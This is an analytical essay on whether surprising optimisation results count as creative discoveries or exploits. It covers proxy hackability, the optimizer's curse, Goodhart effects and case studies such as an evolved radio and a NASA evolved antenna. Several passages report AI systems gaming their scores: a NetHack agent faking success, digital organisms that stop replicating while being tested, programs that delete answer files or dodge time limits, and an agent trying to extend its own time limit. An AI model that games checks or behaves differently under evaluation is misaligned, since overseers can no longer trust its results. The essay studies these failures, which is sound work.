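Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why an open-ended system must be both novel and learnable to an observer. If the television shows random noise, the observer soon learns the statistical pattern and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, the observer may see something new, but earlier channels do not help to predict the next. Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo meets both conditions for human players, because people learn from its play and it then finds strategies that beat even those who have learned. Whether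 a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

Neither condition requires usefulness. Only the error measure reflects what counts as interesting, through the features the observer has chosen to learn about. A search that kept finding stranger bugs in a simulator could be open-ended by this definition, even if none of its robots could walk, as long as each bug taught the programmers something that helped them predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also want open-ended systems to produce knowledge that benefits people, but that is a further requirement.

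Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, compare the two ideas directly. The team includes researchers from artificial life and from computational creativity, the field that tries to build creative programs. They find that both ideas involve novelty, depend heavily on context, and lack an agreed definition or standard measure. They also find differences, though they present most of these as questions for later work:

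- Most definitions of creativity require value, while some accounts of open-endedness ask only for continual novelty or growing complexity.
- Open-endedness requires a system to continue. It is less clear whether a program that wrote a few fine poems and then ran out of ideas would fail to be creative.
- Researchers usually judge creative programs by an outside observer's goals. In artificial life, value can instead mean that something helps an organism to survive.

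Soros and colleagues conclude that the two concepts are not generally identical. The difference over value may partly explain why artificial-life researchers are relaxed about loopholes. In 2002 Tim Taylor, one of the first to connect the two ideas, reserved the word "creative" for evolution that produces fundamental novelty, such as new ways for organisms to sense their surroundings. The circuit that became a radio receiver nearly fits that description. As Soros and colleagues observe, Taylor did not discuss value, so the circuit's failure at its task would not count against it.

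### Whether creativity needs intention

Some philosophers would object that a search program cannot be creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intricate snowflake, which may be new and beautiful but is not creative, because no agent made it. Dustin Stokes argues that "creative" is a term of praise, and that accidents do not deserve praise. Wiggins similarly holds that transformational creativity requires a creator to be aware, in some sense, of the rules it changes, and that a happy accident is only "serendipitous" creativity. The program that found the elbow gait contained no rule about keeping feet down, so it could not have rejected one, and if anyone changed the rules of walking, it was the people who watched the video. In 2023 the psychologist Mark Runco proposed adding intentionality and authenticity to the standard definition of creativity, to distinguish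 human creativity from artificial creativity.

Ritchie replies that people usually judge creativity by the product, because they seldom know what went on in the maker's mind, and that programs should be judged the same way. He adds that if a definition of creativity includes a favoured mechanism, nobody can test which mechanisms lead to creativity. The second point is stronger than the first. Even when people don't know how a painter thinks, they assume that the painter meant to paint, and they might well withdraw their praise if they learned that the picture came from an accidental spill.

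Lehman and colleagues concede that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. They still think it "parochial" to deny that evolution is creative when its products would be called creative if people had invented them. This argument appeals to consistency, and it will persuade only those who already think creativity should be judged by its products.

Philosophers who require spontaneity offer a better reply. Maria Kronfeldner and Gaut both argue that someone who foresees exactly what they will make, and exactly how, is not being creative. Some lack of foresight is therefore part of human creativity too, and a blind search has no foresight. The search also has no purpose of its own, although the people who set its objective do. Ritchie allows such people to receive credit. An artist who devises an original method deserves credit for it even if technicians carry it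 out. By analogy, the robot team deserves credit for a search that could find the elbow gait, but it remains unclear who, if anyone, deserves credit for the gait itself.

Some researchers try to answer the objection by building something like intention into the program. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* extends Wiggins's framework with a creator that forms an intention to explore part of the design space when an artefact there surprises it. Soros and colleagues cite similar work as evidence that Runco's proposal lags behind the field, though they acknowledge that philosophers still dispute what intentionality means.

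This dispute matters less for loopholes than it first seems. It affects whether a search deserves praise, but an accidental gait moves just as fast as an intended one, and the fusion controller would have strained the reactor whether or not the controller had a purpose. Whether a result is an exploit or a discovery depends on the intentions of the people it affects.

### Whose evaluation counts

Creativity theory offers no agreed way to choose who judges creativity. Colin quotes Runco and Garrett Jaeger as saying that the standard definition gives the criteria but not who should apply them. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi says the judge may be the creator or the relevant part of society, and he prefers society. He accepts the odd consequence that Van Gogh became creative only after his death, when enough experts had come to value his paintings.

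Colin suspects that this view appeals to people because creative work can change the standards by which others judge it. He quotes Proust on Renoir, whose paintings at first looked wrong to people and later taught them to see Renoirs in the street. Similarly, engineers who first called the elbow gait a pointless aberration might come to think that robots don't need feet, which would make it a perfect aberration.

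But Krakovna and colleagues also fear a change of standards from their imagined navigation system, which satisfies its users by nudging them towards easier destinations. In both cases, the judges end up approving of something they would have rejected at the start. Most people would welcome a painter's influence and resent the navigation system's. They could point to manipulation as the difference, but none of these definitions mentions it. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the error measure in advance, without any knowledge of the system. A similar rule for value would stop a system from winning over its judges, but it would also stop the judges from learning to value something new.

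Colin recommends that researchers state which interpretation they mean whenever they call something creative. They could then say that the fusion controller's use of the auxiliary coils was effective by the norm of keeping the plasma stable but ineffective by the norm of making the reactor last. Rules give sports officials and judges the authority to choose between such norms for human inventions, but nobody has that authority under the standard definition.

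## Why a surprising score is weak evidence of a discovery

Even when everyone agrees whose goals count, it can be hard to tell from a score whether a solution serves those goals. People can see that a candidate has beaten the record, but they have to infer why. Results from reinforcement learning and statistics suggest that this inference is less reliable than it seems, particularly when the score is far higher than anyone expected.

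### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in each situation. Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns by the true reward, and J_proxy(π) the average it earns by the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

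J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy's expected return while lowering the true one.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Also rewarding the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable. The robot may still neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its proxy score leaves the owner worse off. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

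That condition is already demanding, and it becomes almost impossible to meet once the robot can vary its behaviour by degrees. Suppose it can clean each room with any probability, and the proxy values the attic at twice the bedroom. If the robot cleaned the attic 2 percentage points more often and the bedroom 3 points less often, its proxy score would rise, but the owner would have fewer clean rooms on average. A trade like this is possible whenever the proxy and the true reward disagree about the relative value of two things. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. Limiting the agent to policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help.

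For a finite list of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but the designer still has to find it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the analysis to simulators with incorrect physics, like the one in which a robot hooked its legs together and slid. When small variations in policy are possible, an imperfect simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. For simulators, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative.

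The paper that proposes this definition acknowledges that it is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the search would never find the harmful change. It also counts as hackable if some behaviour scores badly on it but would be wonderful, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. So knowing that a proxy is hackable tells us little about any particular high scorer.

The definition also takes the true reward as given. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) summarizes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. Since both definitions require the true reward, neither can settle a case like the elbow gait.

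### What selection does to a noisy score

Suppose now that each candidate does have a true value, and that the evaluator measures it with some error. Write S = V + E, where S is the score, V the true value and E the error. (These letters have nothing to do with Wiggins's.) Assume that V and E are independent and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero. An average candidate then scores zero. The expected true value of a candidate that scores s follows in a few steps:

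1. Because V and E are independent, the covariance of V with S is just var(V).
2. For the same reason, var(S) = var(V) + var(E).
3. Let b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). The remainder V − bS then has zero covariance with S.
4. With normal distributions, zero covariance means independence, so this remainder averages zero whatever the score.
5. The expected true value at score s is therefore bs, or

s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

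A candidate's expected true value is a fraction b of its score s. If true values and errors have equal variance, b is a half. If the errors' standard deviation is three times that of the true values, b is a tenth. The expected shortfall, (1 − b)s, grows with the score, so a candidate with an extremely high score has probably also had a large error in its favor.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is right on average. For instance, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 100,000 such options, it will average about 4.4.

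But as long as b in the formula is positive, a higher score means a higher expected value, so the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, connect this to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage reaches their offspring. They measured the effect in small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, while a program kept the best of four rewrites if it scored higher than the current version. When they selected on 16 test items, only 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead over its generation's average remained on other items. In whole runs that reused the same 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

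Searches that collect many kinds of solution have the same problem in every slot. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) explains that when evaluation is noisy, standard algorithms of this type keep lucky solutions over better ones. A candidate takes a slot after one lucky test, and a better candidate then has to beat that inflated score to replace it.

More testing can reduce this kind of luck, but it is much less effective against exploits. The agent that flipped the red block would collect its reward every time the same program scored it. E therefore includes both luck that varies between tests and persistent flaws in the evaluator.

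### When extreme scores are almost all error

The formula also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Errors caused by software faults may not follow it. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated runner, Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Physics limits how fast a real robot can move, but a bug could make a simulator report almost any speed.

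A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, where true values are normal with standard deviation one and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above one. A candidate could score above 10 with a true value above 3 and an error above 7, but the chance of that is about 4 in a million. An error above 10 would be enough on its own, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Most candidates that score above 10 will therefore have ordinary true values. If the errors were normal too, such scores would usually combine a high true value with a large error, because two fairly large values together are more likely than a single extreme one.

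In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume that value and error are independent and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the selection threshold rises without limit, the expected true value of the candidates above it falls back to that of a random candidate. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an informal post about the same mathematics, shows that in the heavy-tailed case mild selection can improve the true value before stronger selection erases the improvement.

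It is less clear how often real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which learn to predict human ratings of text, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested many combinations of task and reward model on answers whose correctness they could check. Picking the top scorer from a larger pool rarely made the results worse, but every case where it did was in code generation. This exception matters because many recent searches evolve programs.

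Independence is probably the more doubtful assumption. In a critical review of the informal post, one reader objects that a proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it and fails in strange ones. Smiling faces are a decent sign of happy people, for example, but not in a world with more replica faces than people. Kwa and colleagues concede the point and give an example in which dependence alone causes the failure. Suppose true values are normal with standard deviation one, and the evaluator measures every candidate perfectly except the mediocre ones, those within one standard deviation of average. Its errors on these are unbiased and light-tailed, following a normal distribution with standard deviation two. Yet a mediocre candidate scores above 6 about once in a thousand draws, while a candidate truly worth more than 6 turns up about once in a billion, so nearly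 all the top scorers are mediocre.

An error that depends on the behavior being scored resembles an exploit more closely than independent noise does, since an evaluator may judge ordinary walking well and be badly wrong about something bizarre. There is also some evidence that real errors don't fit the simple model, in which errors are independent and normally distributed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that as optimization against a learned reward continued, the true reward rose and then fell. Under the simple model, it could only have risen.

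Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w (c for correct, w for wrong). If the wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, the best wrong answer catches up when the number of candidates reaches roughly

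n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 3,000. A trial run with a few hundred candidates could look reassuring even though a full search with 100,000 would mostly return wrong answers.

### Ten discoveries and a hundred exploits

Suppose a search tries 100,000 candidates, and 110 of them beat the previous best score. If 10 of those are discoveries and 100 are exploits, one picked at random has a 10/110, or about 9 per cent, chance of being a discovery.

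An independent check that passes 95 per cent of discoveries and 5 per cent of exploits lets through 9.5 discoveries and 5 exploits on average, so about 66 per cent of the survivors are discoveries. A second check with the same pass rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, raises the share to about 97 per cent.

| Stage | Discoveries | Exploits | Share that are discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
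| Beat the record | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Also pass one check | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
| Also pass an independent second check | 9.0 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Or pass a second check with the same flaw | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |

In the last row, the two checks always make the same mistakes. Everything that passes the first also passes the second, so the second adds nothing. Running the sliding robot in two simulators with the same bug would be an example. Most pairs of checks probably fall in between. If half of the exploits that fool the first check also fool the second, and the discoveries pass at the same rates as before, the share reaches only about 78 per cent.

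A check also stops being independent if the search can select on its results, because the search will then favour candidates that happen to fool the check. Hu and Tang found that 64 test items that had never influenced selection were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

These percentages depend only on the ratio of exploits to discoveries, not on the total of 100,000. That ratio may worsen at higher scores. If a much higher bar leaves one discovery and 50 exploits, the share of discoveries starts at 2 per cent and one check raises it only to about 28, so the higher record would need more checking. But if the original numbers were reversed, with 100 discoveries and ten exploits, a record-beater would have a 91 per cent chance of being a discovery before anyone checked it. A surprising score is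 therefore weak evidence only where exploits are reasonably common among the top scorers.

All the numbers in this example are pure invention. To replace them, a team would need to know:

- How many discoveries and exploits are among the record-beaters. The team could examine a random sample closely, and counts from people who run language-model-driven searches may offer a rough starting point.
- What share of each the check passes. The team could try it on solutions already known to be good and on known exploits, though new exploits may be harder to catch.
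- How often the checks fail on the same candidates.

These numbers probably won't carry over from one search to another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how common it is and how many candidates the program draws. An exploit that turns up once in 100,000 random candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000 of them, and a 63 per cent chance among 100,000. An evolutionary search may find an exploit much sooner than random drawing, because it can reach one in small steps that each score slightly better.

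The pass rates also depend on which goal the check measures. With the fusion controller, for example, a second measurement of the plasma would not have revealed the strain on the reactor.

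## What first-hand accounts from researchers show

The two large collections of researchers' stories about their own searches explain in detail how particular surprises came about. They are much less useful for counting exploits and discoveries, mainly because of how the editors gathered the stories.

### How the editors gathered the stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the people behind each chosen story co-authors. The paper first appeared in 2018, and Lehman and colleagues published the journal version in *Artificial Life* in 2020. They sorted the stories into four groups:

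- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score asked for something the researcher did not want. A program-repair system that was supposed to fix a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.
- Unintended debugging, where the search exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware. A controller for braking aircraft applied a force so large that the simulator's number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a gentle landing.
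- Exceeded expectations, where the solution was legitimate but nobody had considered it, or people had thought it impossible. The elbow gait is in this group.
- Convergence with biology, where digital organisms arrived at something found in nature. Some became parasites, which saved space by running a neighbour's copying code instead of carrying their own.

Dharna and colleagues describe their 2026 collection as a sequel. Its 26 stories come from across machine learning and represent the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves. The other ten come from papers, blog posts and interviews, and the editors checked some of these with the people involved. Four stories are about superhuman play in games, six about flawed rewards, six about weaknesses in the environment, six about large general-purpose models, and four about science. The science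 stories include the fusion controller and a quantum-optics design that its programmer had thought impossible.

Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see, for example, whether a model will blackmail someone. Most of the surprises they report appeared while researchers were working on something else, so it is harder to object that somebody coaxed the behaviour out of the system.

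The groups Lehman and colleagues used in 2018 are less distinct than they look. Their group for exceeded expectations includes digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to overshoot by a step and take a small penalty. But one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Their group for misspecified fitness functions includes neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, and the networks scored well by alternating between eating and not eating, whatever the object was.

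Both searches exploited a regularity in the test. The step counter would presumably fail on a trail of a different length, just as alternation fails when the objects come in random order. The main difference seems to be that the networks' shortcut ruined an experiment about learning, whereas no one objected to the organism's counting.

### The evolved radio

The circuit that picked up radio waves has a more complicated history than the short version suggests. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. The search therefore had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches for connecting them. The computer set up each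 candidate as a real circuit and sampled its output 20 times over two milliseconds. If the average frequency f was above 60 cycles per second, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the average strength of the output, k is a constant, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and f_target is 25,000. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is right, and the ratio equals one when the frequency does not vary. At or below 60 cycles per second, the score was a, so a circuit could score for a strong output even if that output was noise. Layzell needed this rule because a network of transistors is very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, and in his preliminary experiments the search had nothing to build on.

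Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Dharna and colleagues leave this success out of their retelling. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals had to stay steady for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, to pass for the output of a working oscillator.

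The radio therefore exploited a score that rewarded noise and a test that ended too soon. But some of the oscillators that met the specification also depended on accidents of the laboratory, much as the radio did. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When the researchers swapped the transistors of a typical one for supposedly identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. An engineer who wanted a reliable part could not have used such circuits.

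Bird and Layzell were more interested in what the radio suggested about the origin of sense organs. The small bones of the mammalian middle ear descend from bones that once supported gills and later jaws, so evolution made a new sensor from parts that had other uses. They argue that a device can also develop a new sensor if it is physical, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. They knew of only one earlier example. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask grew iron threads in a chemical solution and rewarded useful behaviour with more electric current. In about half a day, he trained the threads to distinguish two tones.

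They also argue that this would be impractical in simulation, because a programmer has to decide in advance which stimuli exist and how each affects the sensor. That seems broadly right, though a case in the 2026 collection complicates it a little. Neural networks that turned aerial photographs into maps and back learned to hide details of the photograph in a nearly invisible pattern on the map. Nobody had specified this channel, which existed entirely in software. But it carried information between parts of one system, which is quite different from sensing a new feature of the outside world.

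The evolved radio was of little use as a device, since nobody listened to anything on it. It is probably best described as an exploit that led Bird and Layzell to a discovery, which they could make only because they investigated why a high-scoring circuit did not work.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that is notoriously hard for learning programs. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of captions from the game and choose the preferred one in each. They turned these preferences into a reward and used reinforcement learning to train an agent on it. One test was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier methods had often failed at this, and the new agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

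When the researchers looked at what the agent was doing, they found that it had stayed on the first level. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the project, lists the steps:

1. The agent runs in circles and survives for thousands of time steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which is hallucinogenic. Monsters now look like random characters from elsewhere in the game.
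3. It lets another monster come close, and tries to stay alive beside it without attacking.
4. Eventually the monster happens to look like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success records one.

This is clearly an exploit of the task, because the agent never met the Oracle. It is harder to judge as problem-solving. The agent had to survive for a long time, recognize a particular monster and then suppress its usual habit of fighting, which takes much more skill than flipping a block. It also broke none of the game's rules. Hallucination is supposed to change how monsters look, and the success test was flawed because it relied on appearance. Checking which level the agent was on would have exposed the trick.

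Earlier algorithms had not found this route. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the language model's reward had made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game. If so, a faulty test can look sound for years because no agent survives long enough to exploit it. But the strength of the search does not fully explain the behaviour. D'Oro reports that it appeared when the agent optimized a combination of two rewards that each produced acceptable behaviour alone, and only with some wordings of the prompt. A team that tested the rewards separately or used another wording could have missed the problem.

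### The solution that seemed too small

Researchers can also mistake a good solution for an exploit. In one of the 2018 stories, Babak Hodjat was testing a system for evolving programs across many computers. The task was to build a multiplexer, which receives several inputs and passes on the selected one. The system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do the job.

The experimenters suspected that the solution exploited a bug in the scoring, so they ran it on every possible case. It passed them all. This test was feasible because the number of cases is finite. For example, a multiplexer with eight data lines and three lines for choosing among them has 11 on-or-off inputs, which makes 2,048 cases. When the team studied the code, they found that the solution relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. This order partly made up for the missing rules.

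Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution, which it is on the software where it evolved. It might well fail on software that evaluated rules in a different order, just as some of the oscillators failed without the soldering iron. The dependence is less worrying here because a programmer can find out the order and keep it fixed.

The aircraft-braking story began in much the same way. The researcher had expected a hard problem and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, and in this case he was right to be. Nobody could have told from the score whether either result was valid, so a rule of throwing out impossible-looking results would have rejected a correct multiplexer along with the faulty brakes.

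### What the editors conclude about creativity and safety

Lehman and colleagues argue in their collection that evolution is inherently creative, in computers as well as in nature, and suggest that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. In their own collection, Dharna and colleagues extend the claim to reinforcement learning and other kinds of AI, which they say can produce new knowledge as well as recombine what people already know.

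The accounts differ more on safety. The 2018 paper mostly gives practical advice, such as watching simulated solutions regularly and supervising real-world uses carefully. It is fairly optimistic about fixes, reporting that better scoring and a few prohibitions eventually led the program-repair system to produce working programs. It also proposes that evolutionary search could help people develop intuitions about incentives before they design rewards for more powerful systems.

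Writing in 2026, Dharna and colleagues are more pessimistic than the earlier accounts. They argue that patching known exploits cannot reliably prevent new ones, and that people will not be able to inspect everything that more capable models do. They expect an arms race between safeguards and ways around them. In one of their examples, agents in the combat game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemies whose shields could regenerate. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers fixed this, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, so that the game's own software took over and fought for them.

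In a similar case from the 2018 collection, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it. When he made the test conditions match their normal environment, they evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test. He then tracked replication rates along each line of descent, and this worked. Repeated patching can therefore succeed, at least in a small, closed world where the researcher can measure everything.

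Dharna and colleagues also claim that large general-purpose models "supercharge" these failures. The NetHack agent supports this, but a Minecraft example supports it only partly. A glitch let an agent collect the reward for crafting an item without making it. A model trained on a wide range of human play exploited the glitch, while a version trained only on the first few minutes of play, when people do a lot of basic crafting, did not. So prior knowledge can also keep an agent from exploiting a loophole, depending on what the agent has learned.

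### What stories can establish

The accounts are strong evidence that surprise recurs across methods. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that walked, and got tall, rigid ones that scored well by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related designs. The program-repair system in the 2018 collection once evolved a program that deleted the files holding the correct answers. Programs from FunSearch, a much later system built on a language model, altered the computer memory where the correct answer was stored. The program-repair system also evolved programs that avoided a limit on processor time by sleeping forever. A language-model agent in the 2026 collection tried to extend its time limit when its experiments ran out of time.

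These systems have little in common except that each optimized a score, so the cause probably isn't a quirk of any one algorithm. Other parallels are weaker. Dharna and colleagues compare the elbow gait to a humanoid that moved on its hips, but both searches were designed to find gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, so the resemblance is less surprising.

Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable an event was. They ask readers to make allowances for this when a result looks like one the researchers should have foreseen, and argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. It seems fair to make these allowances for Layzell. He had a good reason to reward noise, and half of his runs worked, though once someone has explained the radio it looks obvious that such a score will favor amplifiers.

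Nobody knows how many searches the stories came from, so their number and variety do not really suggest that surprise is common, as Lehman and colleagues say they do. If the 90 submissions came from 300 projects, nearly a third of the projects had a surprise worth reporting, but if they came from 10,000, fewer than one in a hundred did. Many researchers with a good story may also never have seen the call for submissions. Bird and Layzell, unusually, report the number of runs in their radio experiment, but they do not say how many of the circuits were radios.

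The collections also cannot show what share of surprises are useful. The 2018 anecdotes appear under 27 headings, of which 16, or 59 per cent, are in the groups for exceeded expectations and convergence with biology. In the 2026 collection, 8 of the 26 stories, or 31 per cent, concern superhuman play or science, and some of those eight also include exploits. The editors covered different fields and chose stories for different purposes, so the lower percentage in 2026 is not evidence that searches became less useful.

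First-hand accounts also have a bias that no editor could remove, because they include only the surprises that somebody noticed. A researcher discovered the radio by examining the output of a high-scoring circuit. If an exploit had looked like ordinary success, researchers would have reported it as a good result.

Lehman and colleagues propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, though they admit that it would still rely on self-reports. To help establish how often searches produce exploits or discoveries, the survey would also have to cover searches in which nothing odd happened and what the odd results turned out to be when someone checked.

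## Surprising designs tested in the physical world

Babak Hodjat could check his suspiciously small multiplexer by running it on every possible input. Engineers cannot test an antenna or a fusion reactor that exhaustively, so they build the design and measure it. Physical trials are good at catching exploits that depend on a simulator bug, since a robot that slides along the ground in faulty software will stay put on a laboratory floor. Trials are less good at catching a faulty objective, because a physical design can also score highly on the wrong quantity, as the evolved radio did with real transistors.

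### A bent wire in orbit

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues had used an evolutionary search to design one of the mission's antennas, a short wire bent at odd angles. They describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space, and doubt that an expert would have come up with the shape.

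The satellites needed a fairly even signal over a wide range of directions. Engineers use gain to compare an antenna's signal strength in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. A gain of 0 decibels means equal strength, and 3 decibels means about twice as strong. The mission first required a gain of at least 0 decibels at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. The antenna also had to weigh under 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and reflect little power back towards the transmitter.

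Each candidate was a small program for making an antenna. One command added a straight piece of wire, and three others turned the direction of the next piece about the x, y or z axis. The program had the form of a tree, so the wire could branch. At first the search evolved a single arm, and the software added three copies at right angles to it. The score multiplied three penalties, and lower was better:

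F = vswr × gain_error × gain_outlier

The term vswr is the voltage standing wave ratio, a measure of reflected power that equals 1 when no power is reflected. Its penalty was steep above the required ratio, milder just below it, and flat below 1.1, so the search gained nothing by lowering it further. The term gain_error measures how far the gain was from its target, and gain_outlier counts the directions in which the gain fell below the minimum.

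The best design met the requirements, and the team built it. During its tests for flight, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, and the antenna also had to work within 40 degrees of its axis. The four-armed antenna could not do this because its symmetry left no signal along the axis.

The team switched to a single arm. They also banned branches, having found branching wires hard to make precisely enough. Then they revised the score. If g is the gain in some direction, T a target and L a lower limit, the penalty for that direction before weighting was:

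- 0 if g is at least T;
- T − g if g lies between L and T;
- (T − L) + 3(L − g) if g is below L.

For most angles T was 2 and L was 0, so a gain of 1 was penalized 1 point and a gain of −1 was penalized 5. The mission required a gain of only 0 decibels in the directions that mattered most, so a design that reached its target there had a margin of 2 decibels. The team also replaced the count of outliers with a penalty for uneven gain around the axis, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

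The team adapted the search and evolved a new antenna in less than a month. According to Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, the team used two evolutionary algorithms and built the best antenna from each, and after the orbit changed they built two more, one of which NASA approved for flight. Tests in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves, confirmed that the chosen antenna met the requirements. The spacecraft operated successfully throughout the mission.

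NASA had also hired a contractor, who produced a conventional antenna with four helical wires. Each satellite carried one antenna on top and another underneath, so the team compared pairs on a mock-up. Two of the contractor's antennas reached an efficiency of 38 per cent, a mixed pair reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one, and needed one fewer circuit.

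These figures warrant a little caution because the measurements Linden and colleagues plot for a mixed pair come from an evolved antenna other than the one that flew. The researchers also describe the flown design as one of the mission's antennas. If the other was the contractor's, the 80 per cent figure is more relevant than the 93 per cent one.

Even so, the antenna is about as clear a discovery as a search can produce. Its shape was strange, but the mission had no requirement about shape, and the chamber tests measured what the mission needed. Whether a design counts as a discovery depends heavily on the list of requirements, though, and the four-armed antenna satisfied all of them only until the orbit changed.

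### How far to trust a simulator

The same group evolved one element of a 46-element antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. They ran about 150 evolutionary searches, improved the best design from each with small random changes, and repeated this step with the best 23. Only one of the 23 exceeded the specification. They moved that design to a more accurate simulator, tuned it with another evolutionary run, and built it. Measurements of the built antenna largely agreed with the simulation, but NASA's managers had not yet decided whether to use it.

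The specification required a gain of more than 15 decibels straight ahead, and the score rewarded improvement up to 15.25. Linden and colleagues explain that a design needs a margin because simulation is never completely accurate. Some researchers add noise to the simulator for a similar reason. The last evolutionary run could have exploited any fault in the more accurate simulator, so only the measurements on the finished antenna were a fully independent check.

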